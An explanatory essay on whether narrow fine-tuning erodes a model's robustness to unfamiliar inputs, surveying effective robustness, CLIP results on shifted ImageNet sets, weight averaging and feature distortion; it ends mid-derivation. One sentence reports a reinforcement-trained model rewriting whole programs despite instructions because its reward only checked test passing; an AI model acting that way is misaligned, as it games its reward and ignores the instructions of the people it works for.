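# Does fine-tuning a model for peak performance on a narrow task make it less robust to unexpected inputs?

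## What the question means and how robustness is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model on a narrower task than its original one. Developers first pretrain most current models on a large and varied body of data. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, books and code, while an image model learns from millions of labelled or captioned pictures. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model for a particular task, such as sorting one collection of photographs into categories, repairing faulty programs or solving competition mathematics.

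Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's performance on the chosen task while making it much worse at others. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examined eight published language models that their makers had fine-tuned on worked mathematics. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, rose from 11.3% before fine-tuning to 56.0% after it. The average score on a test of following simple instructions about the form of an answer fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. Researchers call such a loss of earlier abilities forgetting.

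Robustness is a broader notion, meaning how well performance holds up on inputs that nobody planned for. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, gave one reason to suspect that narrow training reduces it in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that developers don't have to choose data for pretraining because they use "everything". For reinforcement learning they have to choose tasks, and they tend to take their ideas from the tests on which they want to look good. Sutskever likened the result to a student who drills for a single kind of contest. Whether his suspicion is right depends a good deal on what counts as an unexpected input and what the model is compared with.

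### Two ways to fine-tune a language model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y, written by people or by another model, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x, and let E stand for an average. The objective is:

> SFT: maximise E[ log p(y | x) ], where the pairs (x, y) come from the example set.

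Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers, only problems whose solutions a program can check. The model writes its own attempt y. The checker returns a reward r(x, y) of 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable:

> RLVR: maximise E[ r(x, y) ], where x comes from the problem set and the model itself draws y from p(· | x).

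The formulas differ in where y comes from. SFT is usually off-policy, meaning that the text comes from another source. It pushes the model to match that text word by word, even where the model would have worded a correct answer differently. RLVR is on-policy: it trains on text the model has just produced, so it can't reward an approach the model never tries. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in program repair. The SFT model made small, human-looking edits that often failed to fix the bug. The RLVR model fixed more bugs but tended to rewrite the whole program, although the prompt told it not to, because the reward depended only on passing the tests. RLVR also applies only where a reference answer exists, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), whereas training on human preferences uses a learned scoring model and can cover open-ended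 requests.

Neither objective contains a term for prompts outside the training set. Some RLVR recipes penalize the model for moving its outputs away from the original model's, but they compute this penalty on the training problems too. Any change in behavior on other inputs is therefore a side effect, so experiments are needed to determine whether robustness falls.

When developers fine-tune an image classifier, each example answer is a category label, and training raises the probability of that label. Developers either change all the model's weights (full fine-tuning) or train only a new final layer and keep the rest of the model fixed (linear probing).

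### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Test inputs are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Suppose developers fine-tune a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, including "lemon". A new ImageNet photograph of a lemon is ID. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) shows OOD images of lemons from five other test sets, including a pencil-style sketch, an artistic rendition and a lemon in an unusual household scene. The correct label is "lemon" for every image, and people often do about equally well on all of these sets.

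Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models to estimate the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a meal from an English description. Other English meal descriptions are in-distribution (ID) for these models, while descriptions in other languages are out-of-distribution (OOD). The message "Hello, world!" is also OOD, and a fine-tuned model output a carbohydrate value in response to it.

Both terms are defined relative to the fine-tuning data, which can be misleading. Sketches may be called "out-of-distribution" even if the model saw thousands of them in pretraining. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the two terms for this reason. For language models, the scoring rule and the prompt format are also part of the distribution, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes explicit. A model can give a correct answer and still lose marks because it isn't in the form the test requires.

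"Unexpected input" covers at least four situations, and later cases give different verdicts on each.

Natural shift is a change that arises without an attacker, such as a new hospital, a new camera, or sketches in place of photographs. In adversarial alteration, an attacker deliberately changes an image by amounts too small for a person to notice in order to cause an error. Robustness to one does little to predict robustness to the other. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One natural shift was ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by the same method as the original. Among the models built or trained differently from the standard ones, robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attack and 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions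 such as blur and noise.

A different kind of task changes what the model has to do, not only how the input looks. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics might have to write code or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning may have displaced a skill that the mathematics training never exercised.

Finally, some inputs have no valid answer, and the model should recognise this. Researchers measure how often it does so, because there is no correct label for ordinary accuracy to use. When requests had nothing to do with food, the original versions of the three nutrition models recognised the mismatch 98.8% of the time on average, compared with 22.6% for the fine-tuned versions. The training set contained only meals, so the correct response in training was always a number.

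### Three yardsticks for "erodes"

The simplest measure of lost robustness is the drop in accuracy on OOD inputs from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one. People who have to live with the model's mistakes will care about this measure first. But it combines changes in robustness with changes in general skill at the task. A model that gets better at recognising lemons in general will also recognise more lemons in sketches, so a small rise in OOD accuracy can hide a loss of the robustness that set the pretrained model apart.

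In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they proposed effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy expected there of an ordinary model with the same standard-test accuracy.

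> effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

The baseline β comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models, in their case 78 standard ImageNet classifiers. The fit is much better after a rescaling of both accuracies with the logit function, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The rescaling stretches the top of the scale, where going from 98% to 99% halves the errors while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline out as

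> logit(β(a)) = w · logit(a) + b,

with a slope w and an intercept b taken from the fit.

A hypothetical example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose that the fitted line has slope 1 and that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 75% ID accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60% accuracy, under the shift. At 85% ID accuracy, the odds fall from 5.67 to 1 to 2.83 to 1, or 74% accuracy. The table also includes the same pretrained model adapted by another method.

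| Hypothetical model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Baseline predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 75% | 68% | 60% | +8 |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 72% | 74% | −2 |
| Adapted another way | 83% | 75% | 71% | +4 |

Fine-tuning raised raw OOD accuracy by 4 points, but it reduced effective robustness, turning an 8-point lead over ordinary models into a 2-point deficit. The last row measures loss relative to another method. The fine-tuned model scores 3 points lower on OOD inputs than the alternative, so its training achieved less robustness than was possible. All three results are true together, and a headline about fine-tuning and robustness may be based on any of them.

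The pattern in the first two rows occurs in practice. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) found that the effective robustness of pretrained image models declined during fine-tuning while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising.

Effective robustness can also be positive when training has lowered OOD accuracy, so it should not be the only measure. Taori and colleagues took models trained to withstand adversarial attacks and tested them on neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to people. The models' effective robustness averaged +6.7 points. Yet among those with one common design, ResNet-50, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. Their effective robustness was positive largely because their accuracy on the standard test had fallen. Effective robustness is best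 used to explain where a model's score comes from, and raw OOD accuracy to measure how many errors a user will encounter.

### Why so many models fall on one line

The baseline is useful because, for many natural shifts, models with equal ID accuracy have nearly equal OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, a straight line relating the rescaled ID and OOD accuracies accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a re-collected test set. For 162 models of satellite images, tested on later years and on the region where accuracy was lowest, it accounted for 98.4%. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour search lay on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings changed a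 model's ID and OOD accuracy together, so the model stayed on the line.

One explanation is that models resemble each other more than their designs suggest. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. The chance that the weaker model got an image right while the stronger got it wrong was below 9% for every pair, and below 5% for about three quarters of them. So roughly the same images are hard for all the models, which differ mainly in how many they get right. If a shift does not change the order of difficulty too much, a model's accuracy on the old test determines its accuracy on the new one. Mania and Sra prove that when models are this similar and the shift is limited in this way, the accuracies must lie close to a line, and that neither condition is enough alone.

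Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model that also shows when the line should break. Imagine two classes of data as round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions, centred at +μ and −μ with spread σ. A classifier that separates them by a flat boundary with direction θ is correct with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Now shift the data: shrink or stretch the centres by a factor α, push them by an amount β (here just a number) in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. Undoing Φ on both sides gives

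> Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / |θ|).

In a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. What remains is a straight line with slope α/γ for every classifier, good or bad. (Φ⁻¹, the probit, is a close relative of the logit.)

The argument holds only if θ is independent of Δ. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose Δ to lower its accuracy, so adversarial accuracy does not follow the line. Pretraining can also break the independence, but in a way that helps the model. If the pretraining data contained some information about the shift, the pretrained model may be above the line, and fine-tuning on ID data alone may then move it back down. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern with CIFAR-10, where models pretrained on ImageNet were off the usual line when applied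 directly but on it after fine-tuning. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, however, fine-tuned models followed a different line.

The line has other exceptions. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models with higher ID performance did worse OOD (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). On such data, selecting models by ID score discards the most robust candidates.

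Measured effective robustness also depends on the choice of ID test. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the web collection YFCC. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when YFCC images were. A model looks effectively robust when the ID test doesn't match its training data, because it scores low on that test and the baseline therefore predicts low accuracy on unexpected inputs. So part of the effective robustness that a web-trained model loses when fine-tuned on ImageNet may be an artefact of the measurement.

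Language models show a similar regularity. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models during training) to fit curves relating prediction error on general text to error on test questions. The pretraining data largely determined the curve, while model size and architecture had little effect. But the study had no matched pairs of ID and OOD tests like those for images. Without such pairs, researchers have no ready baseline to subtract, and evidence on fine-tuned language models consists mostly of raw scores and comparisons between methods.

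### Keeping old abilities and extending new ones

A fine-tuned model can fail on an unfamiliar input because it has lost an earlier ability or because its new skill does not carry over. A single reply from the nutrition models can show the first problem without the second. On meal descriptions in languages other than English, fine-tuning reduced the average error of the estimates from 85.6 to 59.6, so the new skill extended well beyond the English training data. But the share of replies in the user's own language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. Testing only one of these abilities would have missed either the improvement or the loss.

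The task doesn't require this trade-off. Tang and colleagues had the original model write the final answer after seeing the fine-tuned model's reply. It used the right language 73.7% of the time, with an error of 63.6.

Training a model on one task can affect its performance on others because it changes which approach the model tends to use, and an approach that suits one task may be useless for the next. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. In samples of the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their account, reinforcement strengthens the strategies that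 worked on the training problems. Performance on another task improves if those strategies also solve it, and declines if the task needs a strategy that training made less likely.

A model that stops using a strategy after fine-tuning may not have lost it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small language models pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences that omitted some of its rules. The models soon stopped showing the old behaviour, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. A lower score after brief fine-tuning may therefore reflect a change in behaviour more than a loss of knowledge, though the user gets a wrong answer either way.

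## CLIP and other large image models fine-tuned on ImageNet

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning an image model removes knowledge or only changes how the model uses it, because they can retrain the final layer alone and leave the other layers unchanged. Much of this evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web and released in 2021. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labels.

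CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder g turns a picture x into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder h does the same for a caption s. Pretraining adjusts both networks so that a picture's vector is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the category whose caption matches best:

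> predicted category = the j that maximises ⟨g(x), h(s_j)⟩,

where s_j is the caption for category j and the brackets stand for the inner product, a measure of similarity. The caption vectors do the work of a final layer. Linear probing replaces them with weights fitted to ImageNet's labels, while full fine-tuning changes the image encoder as well.

### Accuracy on five shifted test sets

Researchers usually test the fine-tuned model on five sets of images that share ImageNet's categories. ImageNet-V2 is a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 of the categories, such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 categories with ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, drawn from 200 categories.

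Wortsman and colleagues tabulated the percentage of images that a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, classified correctly. The first two rows below are the figures published with CLIP, and the others come from the Wortsman team's own runs.

| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (published) | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 | 73.3 |
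| Linear classifier (published) | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| Zero-shot (rerun) | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Linear classifier (rerun) | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

In the published figures, the linear classifier raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell by 1.5. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs most resemble the training data. It fell on the other four sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. In the rerun, accuracy rose and fell on the same sets, but the average loss was smaller, at 0.8 points.

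The image encoder stayed frozen in these linear-classifier experiments, so the features that zero-shot CLIP used to recognise a sketched lemon were unchanged. Accuracy on sketches still fell, which means that altered features, discussed in the next section, can't fully explain the loss of robustness. The new final layer weighted the same features in a way that worked better for ImageNet photographs and worse for sketches.

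Full fine-tuning hurt robustness more. Compared with the zero-shot rerun, it lowered average accuracy on the shifted test sets by 4.8 points and accuracy on ImageNet-A by 12.3. The ImageNet-A photographs were chosen because they were hard for a network trained on ImageNet, and a model fine-tuned on ImageNet may learn some of the same mistakes, so part of that drop may come from how the dataset was built. But accuracy also fell by 9.2 points on ImageNet-R, whose images were not chosen that way.

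Whether full fine-tuning is a bad choice depends on how often unusual images turn up. It raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points and lowered average accuracy on the shifted datasets by 4.8. For a user whose images include both kinds, the fine-tuned model would make more errors overall only if more than two-thirds of the images were shifted. Fine-tuning is a worse choice for someone who cares mainly about the rare cases.

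### How the advantage fades during training

These results compare only the start and end of fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues tested models after every epoch, or pass through the fine-tuning data. Most were Big Transfer (BiT) models, which learn from labelled images rather than captions. They were pretrained on standard ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and tracked effective robustness, which is how far OOD accuracy exceeds what ID accuracy predicts.

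Effective robustness rose at first, peaked, then faded as training went on. Models that started from random weights never showed a significant amount. Raw OOD accuracy kept rising, which seems to conflict with CLIP's falling scores. The difference is probably that CLIP can label ImageNet pictures before any fine-tuning, so it has accuracy to lose, whereas a BiT model normally begins fine-tuning with an untrained final layer and can only improve. But both kinds of model lose their lead over ordinary models of equal ID accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP with a linear classifier had no effective robustness left.

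Pretraining on larger random fractions of JFT raised the peak until it levelled off, perhaps because every run had the same number of training steps. Larger and more diverse datasets also raised the peak, as did larger networks. An extra round of narrower training lowered it. One model, trained on ImageNet-21k and then on standard ImageNet before being fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, peaked about a point lower than a model that went straight from ImageNet-21k to CIFAR-10. Changing the learning rate, changing the loss function or training only the last layer made little difference.

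After fine-tuning on ImageNet, one JFT-pretrained model had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Whether fine-tuning removes effective robustness can therefore depend on the distribution shift being tested.

Andreassen and colleagues also looked at which images the models got right. For 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, none of the standard models gave the correct label. The best pretrained model, stopped at its peak, got about 10% of these right. Those 237 images were spread over 198 categories, with no pattern that the researchers could see. By the end of fine-tuning, the model agreed with the standard models about as much as they agreed with each other. This fits the earlier explanation that models fall on one line because the same images are hard for all of them. At first, different images are hard for a broadly pretrained model, but training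 on ImageNet gradually removes this difference.

Attempts to keep the robustness advantage during fine-tuning failed. One attempt used a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. Without it, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. With it, accuracy fell only to 63%, but effective robustness was no better, so preserving performance on the old task evidently does not ensure robustness on the new one. Keeping ImageNet's 1,000 labels during fine-tuning, by mapping the CIFAR-10 categories onto them, did not help either. Training on the hardest examples raised peak effective robustness but lowered final accuracy, and no schedule of easy and hard examples achieved both high robustness and high accuracy.

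### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues had more success with a method that leaves fine-tuning alone and changes the model afterwards. They call it WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual but keeps a copy of the original weights, θ₀, beside the new ones, θ₁. The developer then averages each weight with its counterpart:

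> θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁, with α between 0 and 1.

If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is one network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run. Trying another α requires no new training.

With α = 0.5, the fully fine-tuned CLIP model's average accuracy on the five shifted sets rose from 68.6% to 76.9%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.2% to 86.8%. It also beat the zero-shot model on each shifted set, though only by 0.4 points on ImageNet-R. The gain under shift over the best earlier methods was 4 to 6 points. The approach also worked for other large image models, including BASIC-L, where it added over 7 points under shift and 0.4 on ImageNet. At least on these tests, the accuracy under shift that was originally lost in fine-tuning could therefore be kept without new data.

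WiSE-FT also eases a problem with choosing training settings, which is that ImageNet accuracy alone may not show which settings produce a robust model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, for ten epochs at two learning rates, 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under shift by 8, so choosing by ImageNet score could favor a less robust model. WiSE-FT's weight averaging removed this trade-off even for the model trained at the higher rate. Of the alternatives they tried, only another form of weight averaging, a running average kept during training, did as well.

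The benefit of averaging the weights is easiest to explain when only the final layer has changed, because it is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The models make different mistakes. The zero-shot model tends to have the larger margin between its top two scores on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model has the larger margin on ImageNet. The averaged prediction therefore tends to match that of the model better suited to the image.

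That argument does not apply to full fine-tuning, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. Here the two networks share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues document this but do not explain why it happens or how errors on ImageNet relate to errors under shift. They also have no rule for finding the best α for a particular application.

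### Whether more pretraining data protects the model

If broad pretraining is the source of robustness, a natural remedy is to start from a model with more of it. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested this with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight ImageNet variants: the five sets above and three synthetic ones, with cartoon versions, drawing versions and corrupted versions of ImageNet pictures. The researchers fine-tune a model on one set, test it on the other seven and record the average change in accuracy:

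> change for set i = average over j ≠ i of (accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i − accuracy on j before).

They repeat this for each of the eight sets and average the results. They measure raw loss, without correcting for in-distribution accuracy. The table shows ViT-B/16 models, all of which had standard ImageNet training before the benchmark began. AugReg is a common package of image augmentation and regularization.

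| First pretraining data | Mean accuracy before | After full fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images), AugReg | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million) | 50.1 | 50.0 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million), AugReg | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's captioned images (400 million) | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B captioned images (2 billion) | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 |

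The two models with the most pretraining data started highest and ended far below the rest. Their higher starting points can't explain the gap, since the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg started only 3.7 points below the LAION-2B model and lost one-seventh as much.

The table doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the type of training, because the two largest collections are also the only ones with captions. Among the CLIP models that Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned, the loss grew with the amount of pretraining data. These were smaller ViT-B/32 models that had not first been trained on ImageNet. Their average loss was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after 2 billion.

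The size of the fine-tuning set mattered too. Fine-tuning the LAION-2B model on ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50,000 photographs, lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 68.8% to 36.3%, while the model pretrained on standard ImageNet improved slightly. The validation photographs are as ordinary as those in the training set, so unusual picture styles did not cause the drop. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B CLIP model on smaller subsets of the ImageNet training photographs did more harm than fine-tuning it on larger ones, both to accuracy on ImageNet and to accuracy on the shifted sets.

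The LAION-2B model's large loss in the table depends a good deal on the training settings. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent, a basic training algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW, a common alternative that adapts the size of each weight's updates, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. That would leave its mean accuracy near 57%, well above the standard ImageNet model's starting accuracy of 42.7%. The LAION-2B and OpenAI models were still the least robust by the benchmark's measure, which records the change in accuracy rather than its final level. The evidence that web-scale models lose more in fine-tuning is fairly good, but the stronger claim that a developer ends up worse off by starting with one seems to depend on harsh training settings.

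The cause of the collapse is unknown. The largest change was in one layer of the sixth block, but freezing that layer increased the average loss from 38.1 points to 50.1. Training only the final layer limited the loss to 2.0 points but somewhat reduced accuracy on the new task. WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, only reduced the average loss to 21.6 points, so it recovers much less when fine-tuning has done this much damage.

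### Results from 2026

Several papers from 2026 propose better ways to fine-tune CLIP, and their comparisons show how much of the problem the 2021 method had already solved. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks each image vector into a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of the features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as "ladder" for a fire engine. Their method, SAE-FT, penalizes the model for activating features that were inactive before fine-tuning, but lets it strengthen or weaken those already active. They also tried a plain penalty on the squared change in the image vector. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and four of the five shifted sets, excluding ObjectNet. The accuracies for the older methods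 come from earlier papers, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 43% |
| Penalty on vector change | 82.8 | 64.5 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 78% |

The newest method beats WiSE-FT by 0.2 points under distribution shift and by 1.2 on ImageNet. Keeping 78% of the original features instead of 43% added almost no robustness on these tests, so the share of features a model keeps is a poor predictor of how well it will handle sketches or paintings.

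In this table, plain fine-tuning barely lowers the shifted average. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) also lists 81.3% on ImageNet for full fine-tuning of the same model, but its figures for the same four shifted sets average 54.5%, a loss of 5 points from zero-shot. The two results support opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning harms robustness, despite identical ImageNet scores, presumably because the training recipes differed. The paper also reports about 0% accuracy under adversarial attack for zero-shot CLIP, plain fine-tuning and WiSE-FT. CLIP's robustness to natural shifts did not extend to adversarial attacks, so there was no adversarial robustness for fine-tuning to reduce.

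Other proposals change the training objective. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions. The penalty improved accuracy on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets, and it still helped when combined with weight averaging. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a model's fit to ImageNet can keep improving while its accuracy under shift declines, and proposes a loss function that allows longer training without that decline.

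Preserving the original model is less useful when it was bad at the task. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, Morelli and colleagues list a zero-shot macro F1 score of 11.0 on cameras absent from the training data. Macro F1 gives rare and common species equal weight. Full fine-tuning raised the score to 35.6. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 reached only 30.8, because half of each weight came from a model that could hardly do the task. Wortsman and colleagues had used a larger CLIP model on the same data and found that averaging gave a gain of 6.2 points, so the best mixture depends on the model as well as the task. Fine-tuning made the model much better on unexpected inputs here, so the ImageNet results don't apply to every use of CLIP.

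At the other extreme, fine-tuning on a small and narrow collection can destroy most of a model's ability on unrelated pictures. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on either satellite images or pet breeds, then measured its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 everyday categories. The original model scored 60.2%. After full fine-tuning, the average over four learning rates was 11.3% for the satellite models and 8.5% for the pet models. Morelli and colleagues report a smaller drop on CIFAR-100, from 68.2% to 63.6%, for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied.

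Xia ran the same experiments with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. At the highest learning rate, LoRA reached 91.9% accuracy on pet breeds, slightly better than the best result from full fine-tuning, and still scored 51.9% on CIFAR-100. At the lowest rate, it preserved nearly all of CLIP's CIFAR-100 accuracy but identified only 19.1% of the pets correctly.

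## Full fine-tuning against training only the last layer

Linear probing, which trains only a new final layer, somewhat reduced CLIP's accuracy on unusual images, and full fine-tuning reduced it more. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on a wider range of image tasks and proposed an explanation called feature distortion. Features are the numbers that a network's lower layers compute from an image and pass to the final layer, or head.

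The comparison covered six training collections and ten shifted test sets. In Living-17, for example, the network sorts animals into 17 groups. The training pictures for the "bear" group show black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted test set shows brown bears and polar bears. Entity-30 is built the same way, with 30 broader groups. Some networks were CLIP models, and others had learned from unlabelled pictures by a method called MoCo. The researchers chose training settings by accuracy on familiar images, as a developer without shifted data would have to.

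| Training images | Shifted test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a similar collection from another source | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | New kinds within each group | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | New kinds within each group | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
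| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Mean | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

On familiar images, full fine-tuning was ahead, with an average of 85.1% against 82.9%. Under shift it was 7 points behind.

This loss is relative to linear probing and doesn't mean that fine-tuning made the networks worse than they were before. The MoCo networks could not have done these tasks at all without a trained head. On the new kinds of animal in Living-17, full fine-tuning scored about 4 points lower than linear probing, but a network trained from random weights scored 58.2%, so full fine-tuning kept most of the benefit of pretraining.

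Without DomainNet, linear probing's average lead also shrinks from 7 points to 5. DomainNet was the only dataset on which full fine-tuning did worse on familiar images too (84.5% against 89.4%), perhaps because it has only about 20,000 training images. So part of that 24-point gap is probably because the fully fine-tuned network learned the task badly.

On the four ImageNet rows, full fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 48.1% and linear probing 58.1%. Kumar and colleagues tried three learning rates and found that the choice did not change the comparison much. But Morelli and colleagues list 59.1% for full fine-tuning of the same model, which would close the gap. So, at least on ImageNet, the gap is not an inevitable result of changing all the weights.

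### How features become distorted

Kumar and colleagues explain the gap with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two layers and no non-linear steps:

> f(x) = v · (Bx)

The matrix B turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into k features, and the head v weighs the features to give a prediction. Training minimises the squared error on the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The gradient, which determines how each training step changes B, is

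> gradient for B = 2 · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · v xᵢᵀ.

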